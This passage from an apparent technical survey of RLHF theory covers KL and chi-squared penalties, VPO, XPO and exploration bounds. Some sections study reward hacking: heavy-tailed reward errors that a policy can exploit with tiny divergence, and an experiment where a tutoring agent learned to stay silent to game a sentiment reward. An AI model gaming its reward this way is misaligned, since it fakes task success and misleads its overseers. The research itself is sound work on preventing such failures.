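More data would eventually fix the errors in these examples. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider errors that staying closer to the reference model would not fix. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as true quality plus an error and ask how often the reference model produces a response with a very large error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

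If a response from the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains at least 10 in average reward and diverges by only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million needs to do so only once in 100,000 responses for the same gain, and its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With higher thresholds, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, the same two policies would each diverge by about 10 nats.

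The formula for the tuned model fails in the same way when the reward is heavy-tailed, because it divides by Z, the reference model's average of exp(r/β), and that average is infinite at every β.

The policy with the enormous reward is no better than the reference model, because the two almost always behave identically. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's level as the divergence approaches zero, however high the learned reward goes.

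Their positive result is that if true quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Without independence, this can fail even when the tails are light. Suppose the reward model is accurate on very good and very bad responses, and noisy but unbiased on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then mostly come from mediocre responses that the model overrates, and selecting strongly for high scores brings average quality back to mediocre.

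To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed, except for Starling on random strings, where the evidence was ambiguous. They then searched for token strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable under Llama 7B-chat that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.026.

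These reward models therefore gave a policy little opportunity to use the trick. But a search can't cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Both models are also small by current standards. Some rewards don't come from a reward model and are naturally heavy-tailed, and the paper gives trading profit as an example.

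Even where the tails are heavy, training may not find a policy that exploits them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training with a fixed β would increase both reward and divergence, so true quality could rise too. They expect worse results where designers cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hit a target, since the policy can then gain only by making its rare hacks more extreme. Capping the reward removes the problem but ignores real differences above the cap.

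Light-tailed errors don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also make a response worse.

### When the reference model is itself a guess

The arguments so far assume that designers would not want the responses their reference model rarely gives. But a reference model learns to imitate people from their text, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator is a much weaker constraint than staying close to the people it imitates.

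Imitation training minimizes KL(people || imitator), which heavily penalizes a model for leaving out what people do but barely penalizes it for adding a small probability of something they never do. Suppose people never do X, and the imitator gives X a probability of 0.1% but otherwise matches them. Its KL(people || imitator) is only 0.001 nats. A tuned model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes does X.

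A careful imitator has to assign some probability to things it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues formalize this with an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E, then predicts reward-maximizing actions. No data from before E can distinguish the two. The variant's weight is only halved for each extra bit of program needed to describe the event, the reward and the switch.

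If the extra code took 20 bits, the variant would keep about a millionth of the weight, and the penalty for switching completely to maximizing reward would be at most about 13.9 nats. This matches the one-in-a-million calculation, except that the agent incurs the penalty only once. After the switch, the imitator also predicts reward-maximizing behavior, so continuing adds almost nothing to the penalty, however long the agent runs.

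More training data hardly helps, because it affects the bound only by making unprecedented events more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe budget is therefore barely larger for an imitator trained on far more data.

The theorem concerns an idealized algorithm that no one can run, and it is alarming only if near-maximal reward is bad. To see whether the mechanism appears in real models, the paper trains an agent built on the language model Mixtral 8x7B to play a teacher in conversation with a student, played by an untuned Mixtral. The agent's reward is the positivity of each student reply, as scored by a small sentiment classifier. With the usual fixed penalty per token, the agent either ignores the penalty or learns nothing, so the paper instead uses a network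 that cannot exceed a set divergence over the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student usually replied with nothing too, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which further silence was likely under Mixtral. At 10 nats it did the same less consistently. Ten nats is a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untuned model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

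When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the share of silences was at least as large, even though the divergence per token was lower. A developer who watches only the per-token figure could miss this, since 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. The experiment supports part of the theory, because silence is a simple behavior that the penalty failed to rule out. However, silence was not simple as a result of being optimal, and that link between optimality and simplicity is what makes the theorem worrying for much stronger agents.

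Cohen and colleagues propose putting the pessimism in the reference model instead of the reward. Their reference model is a cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any still-plausible hypothesis about the people being imitated. These probabilities sum to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the leftover probability. If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, an action they would never take gets probability zero, and any limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people themselves. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues mention using several models together, but are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

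### How other penalties compare

Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two models assign to any set of responses, protects less well than KL. A limit of 0.1 lets a model raise the probability of its top-scoring response by 0.1, whether that probability started at one in ten or one in a trillion. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are reward-maximizing ones, even if the reference model perfectly copies the people it imitates.

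Chi-squared is much stricter than KL. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to 41% gives a KL divergence of 5 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 170,000. Because the two have different scales, it helps to calibrate them on a harmless change, such as raising a response's probability from 50% to 90%. A KL limit just large enough to allow that change would let the one-in-a-million behavior reach 3.8%, while the matching chi-squared limit would let it reach 0.08%.

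The strictness of the chi-squared penalty is a drawback for long texts. If token choices were independent, a change worth 0.01 in chi-squared on every token would add up to about 5 nats of KL over a thousand tokens, but chi-squared would compound to about 21,000. Allowing long responses to change at all would require a very small β, which somewhat weakens the protection.

*Correlated Proxies* makes the case for chi-squared without assuming anything about how the reward was learned. It assumes only that the learned reward and the true reward have a correlation r on the reference model's responses. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference model, it proves that

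true gain ≥ (1/r) · (learned gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

Suppose r is 0.9 and training raises the probability of a behavior from one in a million to 1.2%. The KL divergence is the 0.1 nats from the start of this section, but χ² is about 140, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if the learned reward has risen by more than 5.2 standard deviations. When the right-hand side is positive, the trained model is provably better than the reference model, and in that sense has not been hacked. The bound doesn't guarantee that any policy makes the right-hand side positive. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

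The paper's language-model test used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward. Training with no penalty cut the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median score over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. Most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. The 0.13 gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), though the chi-squared runs varied less.

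For tasks with many steps, what the penalty compares mattered more than which divergence it used. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies whose individual doses stayed close to the reference policy's still led to very different blood sugar over time. The reference policy's true score was −72,600. Penalizing the divergence between doses did not improve it, giving −73,400 with KL and −74,800 with chi-squared. Penalizing the divergence between the situations and doses that each policy produced raised it to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. In a pandemic simulation, KL did slightly better than chi-squared on the best version of the penalty. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response, but *Correlated Proxies* predicts that they will differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

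Theorists have largely accepted the criticism of KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) starts from the view that KL does not make training robust enough, credits mixed chi-squared with reducing overoptimization, and analyzes f-divergence penalties as a family. Practice has changed less. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated), most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, and many other regularizers have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

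## How does the sign of one term make training optimistic or pessimistic?

A KL penalty does not depend on how many labels support a reward. The textbook remedy is a confidence interval around each response's reward, but these intervals are very hard to construct for neural networks. Cen and colleagues avoid them by using the fact that many reward functions fit the same comparisons almost equally well. Their method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), favors the reward functions that predict higher value when new labels will be collected (online) and lower value when they won't (offline). The losses for the two settings differ only in the sign of one term.

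### Tilting the fit

Ordinary reward modeling minimizes the loss from the first section, −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which this section calls ℓ(r). VPO measures how much a reward function promises by the best value that any policy could reach under it:

J*(r) = max over π of { E_π[r] − β·KL(π || π_ref) }.

It then fits the reward by minimizing

ℓ(r) − s·α·J*(r), with s = +1 online and s = −1 offline.

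The positive number α sets the strength of the tilt, and α = 0 gives the ordinary fit. Online, a reward function that predicts high rewards can be selected even if it fits the data slightly worse than its rivals, while offline it has to fit the data better than they do. The online version of the idea goes back to a 1982 paper by Kumar and Becker on adaptive control. Cen and colleagues extended it to preference learning and to the offline setting.

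### Removing the free constant

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, but J* depends on that constant. In the three-response example at β = 1, the rewards 0, 3 and −3 give J* = 0.17, while the rewards 10, 13 and 7 give J* = 10.17, although both sets predict the same choices. An online fit could keep lowering its loss by adding larger constants, and an offline fit could do so by subtracting them, without either learning anything about which response is better.

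Cen and colleagues therefore allow only reward functions whose average is zero under a calibration policy, π_cal, which is a distribution of responses that the designer fixes in advance. The simplest choice is the reference model. The rewards 0, 3 and −3 average zero under the reference model because it gives B and C equally often, while 10, 13 and 7 average 10.

The requirement applies to the average over all prompts, so the constant for a single prompt can still vary, which is harmless. For example, raising every reward for one prompt and lowering every reward for an equally common prompt by the same amount leaves the average of J* unchanged.

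### The value as a divergence

J* still looks impossible to compute for text. It equals β·log Z, and Z is a sum over every possible response. The way around this uses a fact from the first section: for the best policy π_r under a reward r, the quantity

r(y) − β·log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) = β·log Z

is the same for every response y. An average of a constant is that constant, whichever distribution does the averaging. Averaging over π_r gives J*(r) by definition, so averaging over π_cal must give J*(r) too. Under π_cal the reward averages zero, which leaves

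J*(r) = −β·E_π_cal[log π_r − log π_ref].

If the calibration policy is the reference model, the right-hand side is β·KL(π_ref || π_r). In the example at β = 1, tuning multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.847, 17.0 and 0.042. The negative logarithms of those factors are 0.17, −2.83 and 3.17, and their average under the reference model is 0.17, which is KL(π_ref || π_r).

DPO's substitution does the rest. Putting the log-ratios in place of the rewards turns the tilted fit into a loss on the language model itself:

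−Σ log σ( β·log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β·log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) ) + s·αβ·E_π_cal[log π(y)].

The first part is DPO. Computing the second requires only responses from the calibration policy and the model's log-probabilities for them. The zero-average requirement is no longer necessary, because the matching reward for any policy can be shifted to have an average of zero. The same algebra works token by token, so the method works unchanged for models that write one token at a time.

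Training lowers the probability of the calibration responses when s = +1 and raises it when s = −1, as supervised fine-tuning on those responses would.

### Two divergences

When the calibration policy is the reference model, VPO involves two KL divergences between the same two models, and they are easy to confuse.

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | KL(π \|\| π_ref) | KL(π_ref \|\| π) |
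| Averages over | the trained model's responses | the reference model's responses |
| Strength | β, inside the value J* | αβ, in the loss |
| Offline | penalty | penalty |
| Online | penalty | bonus |

Only the forward KL changes sign between the online and offline settings. The reverse KL is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, and DPO includes it through β. It stays a penalty in both settings, so a model trained online with VPO is still a reweighted reference model.

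The reverse and forward KL also react to different changes. A model that always answered B would have a reverse KL of 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100, but an infinite forward KL, because it would never give A or C. Offline, the forward KL therefore heavily penalizes a model that stops giving answers the reference model gives. Online, the same property makes the bonus unlimited, since each time the model halves A's probability, the loss falls by another 0.68·αβ. The theory assumes bounded rewards, which limit how far any probability can fall and so keep the bonus finite.

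### The offline sign as a worst case

The second section described an adversary who lowers the model's rewards and incurs a penalty that depends only on β and the reference model. The offline version of VPO also has an adversary, but this one is penalized for contradicting the data.

Since J* is itself a maximum over policies, the offline fit solves

min over r of max over π of { ℓ(r) + α·J(r, π) },

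where J(r, π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π || π_ref). The expression is convex in r, because the logistic loss is convex and J is linear in the reward, and it is strongly concave in π. Under those conditions the order of the two searches doesn't matter. There is a saddle point, a pair of reward and policy from which neither side can improve alone, and the policy in that pair also solves

max over π of min over r of { J(r, π) + ℓ(r)/α }.

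Pessimistic training picks the policy that does best under the least favorable reward, with a penalty of ℓ(r)/α that grows as the reward r fits the comparisons worse. For each policy, this is equivalent to searching over all rewards whose loss is within some margin of the best fit. A larger α shrinks the penalty, which widens the margin and makes training more cautious. The designer sets the margin only indirectly, through α, and Cen and colleagues leave open how to choose α without prior information.

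C's lucky win from the second section shows the difference this makes. The table compares the plain fit, with the cap of 3 on C's reward, with the offline VPO fit at β = 1 and α = 20. The calibration policy is the reference model, and rewards are relative to A.

| Response | Record against A | Plain fit: reward | Plain fit: share | Offline VPO: reward | Offline VPO: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
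| A | – | 0 | 70.9% | 0 | 82.9% |
| B | 381 of 400 | 3.0 | 14.5% | 2.86 | 14.7% |
| C | 1 of 1 | 3 | 14.5% | 1.01 | 2.3% |

Cutting C's reward from 3 to 1 raises the loss by only 0.26 because it affects a single comparison. The same cut to B contradicts 400 comparisons and raises the loss by 68. After division by α, the adversary's penalty is 0.013 for C and 3.4 for B. Either cut would lower the plainly tuned model's value by about 0.3, so the adversary benefits only from cutting C. The model's true average reward rises from 0 to 0.37, slightly more than the 0.33 that explicit lower bounds gave in the second section. VPO achieves this without computing an interval for either response.

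The argument depends on swapping the two searches, a step that can fail for neural networks, as the previous section explained.

### The online sign as a joint search

Online training doesn't require swapping a minimum and a maximum. Minimizing ℓ(r) − α·J*(r) over rewards is the same as choosing a reward and a policy together to maximize α·J(r, π) − ℓ(r), and the order of two maximizations doesn't matter. This may explain why, as Huang and colleagues point out, the offline loss can fail without a convexity condition, while exploratory preference optimization, a closely related online method, still has guarantees for general policies.

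Suppose that no one has labeled B or C yet, and that the reward model can't score either more than 3 above or below A. A plain fit leaves their rewards unchanged, and the tuned model keeps giving each 1% of the time. The optimistic fit gives both the highest reward allowed, since that raises J* the most. The tuned model then gives each 14.5% of the time, so judges soon see many examples of both.

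Now suppose B's wins have fixed its reward at 3, and C has lost once to A. At α = 20, the best fit puts C's reward at the bottom of its range. The bonus would outweigh that loss only if α were above 31. So if the labels are correct, optimism about a bad response lasts only until they contradict it.

But gradient training may not find the optimistic fit. With the reference model as calibration policy, the slope of J* with respect to the reward of y is π(y) − π_ref(y). This slope is zero for every response while the model still equals the reference model, so the bonus alone can't start exploration. Once training has pushed a response's probability below its value under the reference model, the bonus pushes it down further. Whether such bonuses produce real exploration in language models is disputed, and a later section covers this dispute.

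### What the theorems guarantee

Both of VPO's guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the text. Neural reward models don't have this form, so the theorems are evidence about the principle and not about any particular trained model.

The online theorem bounds the regret, the sum over T rounds of the gap between the best policy's penalized value and the current policy's. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most proportional to

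exp(2C + C/β)·√(κ·d·T).

C bounds the size of the feature weights, and κ is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the calibration policy's probability to the reference model's, so κ is 1 when the two are the same. Dividing by T shows that the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T, the standard rate for bandit algorithms that receive numerical scores and use upper confidence bounds.

The exponential has two sources. One is the flatness of the logistic curve at large reward gaps, described in the second section. The other is that labels compare two responses from the current model, while the proof measures reward errors relative to responses from the calibration policy. A tuned model may give one of the calibration policy's responses only exp(−2C/β) times as often as the reference model does, so the data can contain little information about that response.

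These constants are very large at realistic settings. Cen and colleagues' online summarization experiment used β = 0.1. With that value and C = 1, which puts rewards between −1 and 1, the exponential is e¹², about 163,000. With a single feature, and ignoring logarithms and unstated constants, the bound on the average loss per round would drop below 1 only after about 26 billion rounds. The theorem supports the 1/√T rate but gives no useful estimate of how many labels a developer needs.

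For N offline comparisons, Cen and colleagues set α = √N and prove a shortfall of order 1/√N. The constant contains exp(C) but no exponential in 1/β. It also contains two measures of coverage. The first is how well the data cover the features of the best policy, which resembles the single-policy coverage that pessimism usually needs. The second, κ_D, compares the features of the learned policy with those of the calibration policy. Because no one knows the learned policy in advance, the proof can guarantee a small κ_D only if the comparisons vary in every feature direction, which is closer to covering all policies than to covering one. The 1/√N rate is also slower than the 1/n rates that other pessimistic algorithms in the second section reached for the same kind of penalized objective.

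The theory's α grows as √N, but ℓ is a sum over N comparisons, so the weight per comparison is 1/√N and the tilt fades as evidence accumulates. Cen and colleagues copied this in their online summarization runs by dividing α by the square root of one plus the number of training steps.

### Supervised fine-tuning as pessimism

Within the same month of 2024, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reached nearly the same offline loss from the other end. They started from the worst-case problem: choose the policy that does best against an adversary who picks the reward, where the adversary minimizes a weighted sum of the policy's reward and the misfit to the data. To deal with the free constant, they subtracted the average reward of a baseline policy, which does the same job as VPO's calibration policy. Swapping the two searches and applying DPO's substitution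 gave them

DPO loss + ηβ·E_π_base[−log π(y)],

where π_base is the baseline policy and η sets the weight. The second term is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. Developers had already been adding such terms to DPO, and Liu and colleagues offered a reason why they might help.

Their small example shows why. There are three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the dataset holds one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability. A model that splits its answers evenly between a and c, the worst response, therefore minimizes the loss as well as one that always gives a. With a supervised loss on the winning response added, the only solution is the model that always gives a.

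The result depends heavily on the baseline. If π_base were the reference model instead of the winning responses, the supervised term would keep c at its original 10%. Imitating the reference model prevents drift toward c, while imitating the winning responses also removes c but relies on every recorded win being correct. If the label had been wrong, the model trained to imitate winners would have settled on b with the same certainty.

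Liu and colleagues prove a bound on true reward, with no KL penalty subtracted. If the data cover a policy well, the learned policy's reward falls short of that policy's by at most order 1/√N, with β also shrinking like 1/√N. Their analysis of the worst-case problem allows general reward functions, whereas VPO's theorems need weighted sums of features. But the bound includes the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest reward. This factor is about 164,000 for a reward range of 6, as in the A, B and C example. The guarantee applies to their practical loss only under a convexity-like condition on the reward functions, which Huang and colleagues consider unrealistic for language models.

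The supervised term also changes the direction of the update by adding a push toward the baseline responses. Adjusting β in DPO can't add this push, because β only changes how strongly each pair counts, and each pair always pushes its winner up and its loser down.

Liu and colleagues used the preferred responses as the baseline and trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, with η = 0.005. On 150 test prompts per model, GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to DPO's 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. The sampling error is about 4 points, so neither result is convincing alone. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, the new method scored 7.38 to DPO's 7.28 for the first model and 7.92 to 7.69 for the second.

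They also found that DPO steadily lowered the probability of the preferred responses during training, and that their method kept it notably higher. They interpreted this drop as overoptimization. But the added loss directly raises that probability, so the higher probability is weak evidence of better responses.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) derives the same kind of term in a third way. It optimizes for the worst reward in a set of plausible candidates and shows that this amounts to adding a forward KL penalty. It also explains why near-optimal fits are enough to limit the effect of a lucky win. Beyond a certain point, a larger reward gap barely lowers DPO's loss. For C's single win, raising the gap from 3 to infinity lowers the loss by only 0.05, so any set that tolerates a misfit of that size includes a moderate reward for C.

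### The calibration policy in practice

The theory leaves the choice of calibration policy open, and Chi and colleagues call it a design choice in a restatement of VPO. Offline, using the reference model gives a forward KL penalty, similar to a popular conservative method in other areas of reinforcement learning. Using preferred answers from the dataset gives something close to DPO-Positive, a 2024 method that adds a term to stop DPO from making preferred answers less likely.

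In the online language-model experiments, Cen and colleagues calibrated to the policy's own losing responses. DPO already pushes the model away from losing responses, so this bonus encourages unfamiliar responses less than one calibrated to the reference model would. The calibration policy also changes with the policy being trained, while the theorem requires one that doesn't depend on the algorithm.

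Cen and colleagues first tested the offline sign on synthetic problems with 10 and 50 possible responses, using the reference model for calibration. VPO's shortfall, averaged over 50 runs, was consistently smaller than that of a plain maximum-likelihood fit.

Their offline language-model test used ARC-Challenge, a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions. They paired the correct answer to each training question with each incorrect answer, and trained Llama 2 chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and the smaller Flan-T5-XL for 3,000 steps. They tuned each method's settings on validation questions and measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held up on all three models. VPO's advantage was larger for the larger models.

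The result fits the claim that the added term protects against overoptimization, but the calibration policy in this test was the set of correct answers. Offline VPO was therefore DPO plus direct supervised training on the right answer to every question. The comparison included DPO and one variant of it, but no model trained on the correct answers alone, so it can't separate the benefit of pessimism from the benefit of training on those answers. DPO may also have declined for the reason shown in the example of a, b and c. Its loss constrains only the ratio between right and wrong answers, so both can lose probability to text that is not an answer. The test is also weak evidence about long responses from current models, because each answer was a single letter and the models were small 2024-era systems.

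## Does online preference learning need deliberate exploration?

Online training produces new responses even without a bonus, because a language model samples its answers at random. Researchers call relying on this randomness alone passive exploration. Adding optimism, as the online form of VPO does, is worthwhile only if random sampling takes too long to find good responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that it takes too long to find the responses that matter most. Checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one, so preference labels could in principle take a model beyond what its human teachers can write. But the model has to produce the new proof before anyone can judge it, and it is unlikely to do so by chance.

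### How long random sampling can take

In the three-response example, 100 draws from the reference model miss the excellent response B 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Until B appears, comparisons between A and C lower C's probability but give no information about B, so the next 100 draws are about as likely to miss it. Once B appears and wins, the tuned model produces it more often and no further search is needed. Passive exploration therefore takes roughly 100 draws to find a response that starts at 1%, and roughly a million to find one that starts at one in a million.

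The weaker the KL penalty, the rarer a response can be and still be worth finding. Raising a response from probability p to near certainty incurs a penalty of about β·log(1/p), so if its reward is one unit above the alternative, the change improves the objective whenever p is above exp(−1/β). That threshold is one in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about one in 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. With a weak penalty, the best policy can therefore depend on responses that sampling will practically never produce.

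Xie and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for a single prompt with two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model with which online DPO can fail for up to ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β falls, every model it produces in those rounds stays at least 1/8 below the best penalized value.

For example, suppose β is 0.02, B's reward is one unit above A's, and the reference model gives B with probability exp(−1/(8β)), or one time in 518. The bound then covers 259 rounds, which use 518 draws, and there is a 37% chance that none of them produces B. Until B appears, every recorded pair compares A with itself. DPO's loss on such a pair is the same for every model, so training doesn't change the model. The best policy would almost always give B, and its penalized value would be about 0.87 higher.

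The lower bound describes a worst case in which the reference model gets worse as β falls. If the reference model gives B 1% of the time, passive exploration should find it within a few hundred draws at any β. Online DPO fails in the worst case even though it learns from its own responses, because the reference model gives the good response too rarely. This differs from the common complaint that DPO suffers because it learns from another model's responses.

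Developers do use weak penalties. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites best β values of about 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. These values can't be used directly in the bound, because it depends on the ratio of the reward gap to β, and reward scales differ between projects.

### Lowering the probability of familiar responses

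Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, changes online DPO in two places. In each round it draws one response from the current model and the other from the reference model, and a judge compares them. It then chooses the next model by minimizing

α·Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ( β·log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β·log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) ),

where each ỹ is a response that the reference model supplied in some round so far. The second sum is DPO. The first rewards the model for making the reference model's responses less likely. After the last round, XPO returns whichever of its models has the highest penalized value, which a developer can estimate with validation data.

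This loss nearly matches online VPO with the reference model as calibration policy, but VPO draws both responses from the current model. An exact formula for the shortfall explains both of XPO's changes. Write r̂(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the reward that a model π implies, up to a constant, and let π* be the best policy under the true reward r. Then

J(π*) − J(π) = β·E_π_ref[log π − log π*] + ( E_π[r̂ − r] − E_π_ref[r̂ − r] ).

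This holds because E_π[r̂ − r] is −J(π) by definition, and averaging r(y) − β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) over the reference model's responses gives J(π*), as shown in the previous section. The remaining terms cancel.

The first part of the formula is large when the model still gives the reference model's usual responses more often than the best policy would. In the three-response example at β = 1, this part accounts for the untuned reference model's entire shortfall of 0.17. The bonus directly reduces this part by lowering the probability of those responses. XPO is optimistic in the sense that lowering their probability amounts to assuming that the prompt has a better answer somewhere.

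The second part is the error in the implied reward gap between a response from the current model and one from the reference model. XPO draws its pairs this way because labels on such pairs reveal that gap. Xie and colleagues show that their guarantee also holds if the second response comes from any other fixed distribution, or from a random mixture of all the models so far. Drawing both responses from the current model can fail to explore when β is small, even if the reference model covers good responses well.

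### What the guarantee promises and assumes

Passive methods have guarantees that depend on how well the reference model covers good responses. XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible data-collection policy could cover them:

C_cov = min over μ of max over y and π of π(y)/μ(y).

Here μ ranges over all distributions of responses, and π over all the models that training could produce. With three responses, C_cov is at most 3, because a uniform μ gives each response probability 1/3. This bound holds even if B starts with a probability of one in a million, when the ratio of a trained model's probability to the reference model's could reach a million. If training could produce only ten models, C_cov would be at most 10, since μ could be their average. For arbitrary text, however, it could be as large as the number of possible texts. The theorem therefore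 helps only if the models that training can produce overlap a great deal.

After T rounds, XPO's shortfall is at most of order

(V + R)·exp(2R)·√(C_cov·log|Π| / T),

ignoring logarithms of T. R is the range of the rewards, |Π| is the number of candidate models, and V limits how far those models can be from the reference model: none makes a response more than exp(V/β) times as likely, or as unlikely, as before. The bound has no factor exp(1/β), so β can shrink as labels accumulate, and the result then also covers true reward without the penalty.

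This guarantee requires that one of the candidate models be the best policy and that the judge choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. A judge with a systematic bias would lead XPO toward whatever that judge prefers. The number of labels needed also grows as exp(4R), because the error shrinks only with the square root of T. This factor is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and about 26 billion for a range of 6, as in the three-response example. Xie and colleagues regard exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, and say that every earlier guarantee has it.

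The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β approaches zero, where exploration matters most. Gradient training may also miss the minimum because this bonus, like VPO's in the previous section, has zero slope while the model still equals the reference model.

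### Is the penalty enough exploration?

A different line of theory suggests that deliberate exploration may be unnecessary. It starts from the second section's result that, under a KL penalty, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the reward error. The loss in round t can then shrink like 1/t instead of 1/√t, so regret, the total loss over all rounds, can grow like log T instead of the usual √T. Over a million rounds, the 1/t terms add up to about 14, compared with about 2,000 for the 1/√t terms. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the log T rate for algorithms that use upper confidence bounds and observe rewards directly instead of through comparisons. For tasks with many steps, the bound worsens with the number of steps.

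*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* obtains log T regret from comparisons without optimism. In each round the learner draws one response from its current model and one from the reference model, then refits and reweights as in the offline version. This is essentially XPO with α = 0. With rewards between 0 and 1, reweighting keeps every response at least exp(−1/β) times as likely as under the reference model, so the learner always has some chance of drawing an underrated response again and correcting its score.

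That chance can be very small, so the regret bound includes a factor of exp(1/β). *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* also proves log T regret from comparisons, but for an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty. Under the KL penalty, its bound has a factor of 1/β instead of exp(1/β). The table lists these factors alongside the number of rounds online DPO can stay stuck in the construction of Xie and colleagues. The lower bound from that construction doesn't apply to the two largest values of β in the table.

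| β | Rounds online DPO can stay stuck, ½·exp(1/(8β)) | Factor in the greedy bound, exp(1/β) | Factor in the optimistic bound, 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | – | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 490 million | 20 |
| 0.02 | 259 | 5 × 10²¹ | 50 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 100 |

The two sides do not contradict each other, because greedy sampling's regret eventually grows slowly, while XPO's lower bound concerns how long "eventually" can take. At β = 0.02, the greedy bound limits the average loss per round only after more than 10²¹ rounds, so it allows a learner to be stuck for the first 259. The two-response case also delays a greedy learner, because it learns nothing until it draws B. Suppose the reference model gives B with probability exp(−0.8/β). The best policy's penalized value is still 0.2 higher, but finding B by chance takes around exp(0.8/β) draws. Some exponential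 delay is therefore inherent to greedy sampling, not just an artifact of the proof.

The simulations behind the greedy result don't test this regime. They used six possible responses, 25 reward features and β = 1. Greedy sampling had slightly higher total regret than the optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a similar rate. At β = 1, with rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so optimism could not have helped much. Greedy sampling was also competitive in the simulations of *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, which used ten possible responses. The paper attributes this to the randomness that the penalty preserves. It uses greedy sampling only as a baseline and proves no theorem about it.

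The same paper also gives a method that explores without estimating uncertainty. Under the KL penalty, both responses in some pairs come from the current model. In the rest, which make up at least half of all pairs, one response comes from a version of the model reweighted toward high estimated reward and the other from a version reweighted toward low estimated reward. These contrasting pairs help when the reward estimates are badly wrong in either direction. The method's shortfall shrinks like 1/T, but the proof covers only the limit of many labels and doesn't bound how long a rare response can go undiscovered.

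### Comparisons that reveal too little

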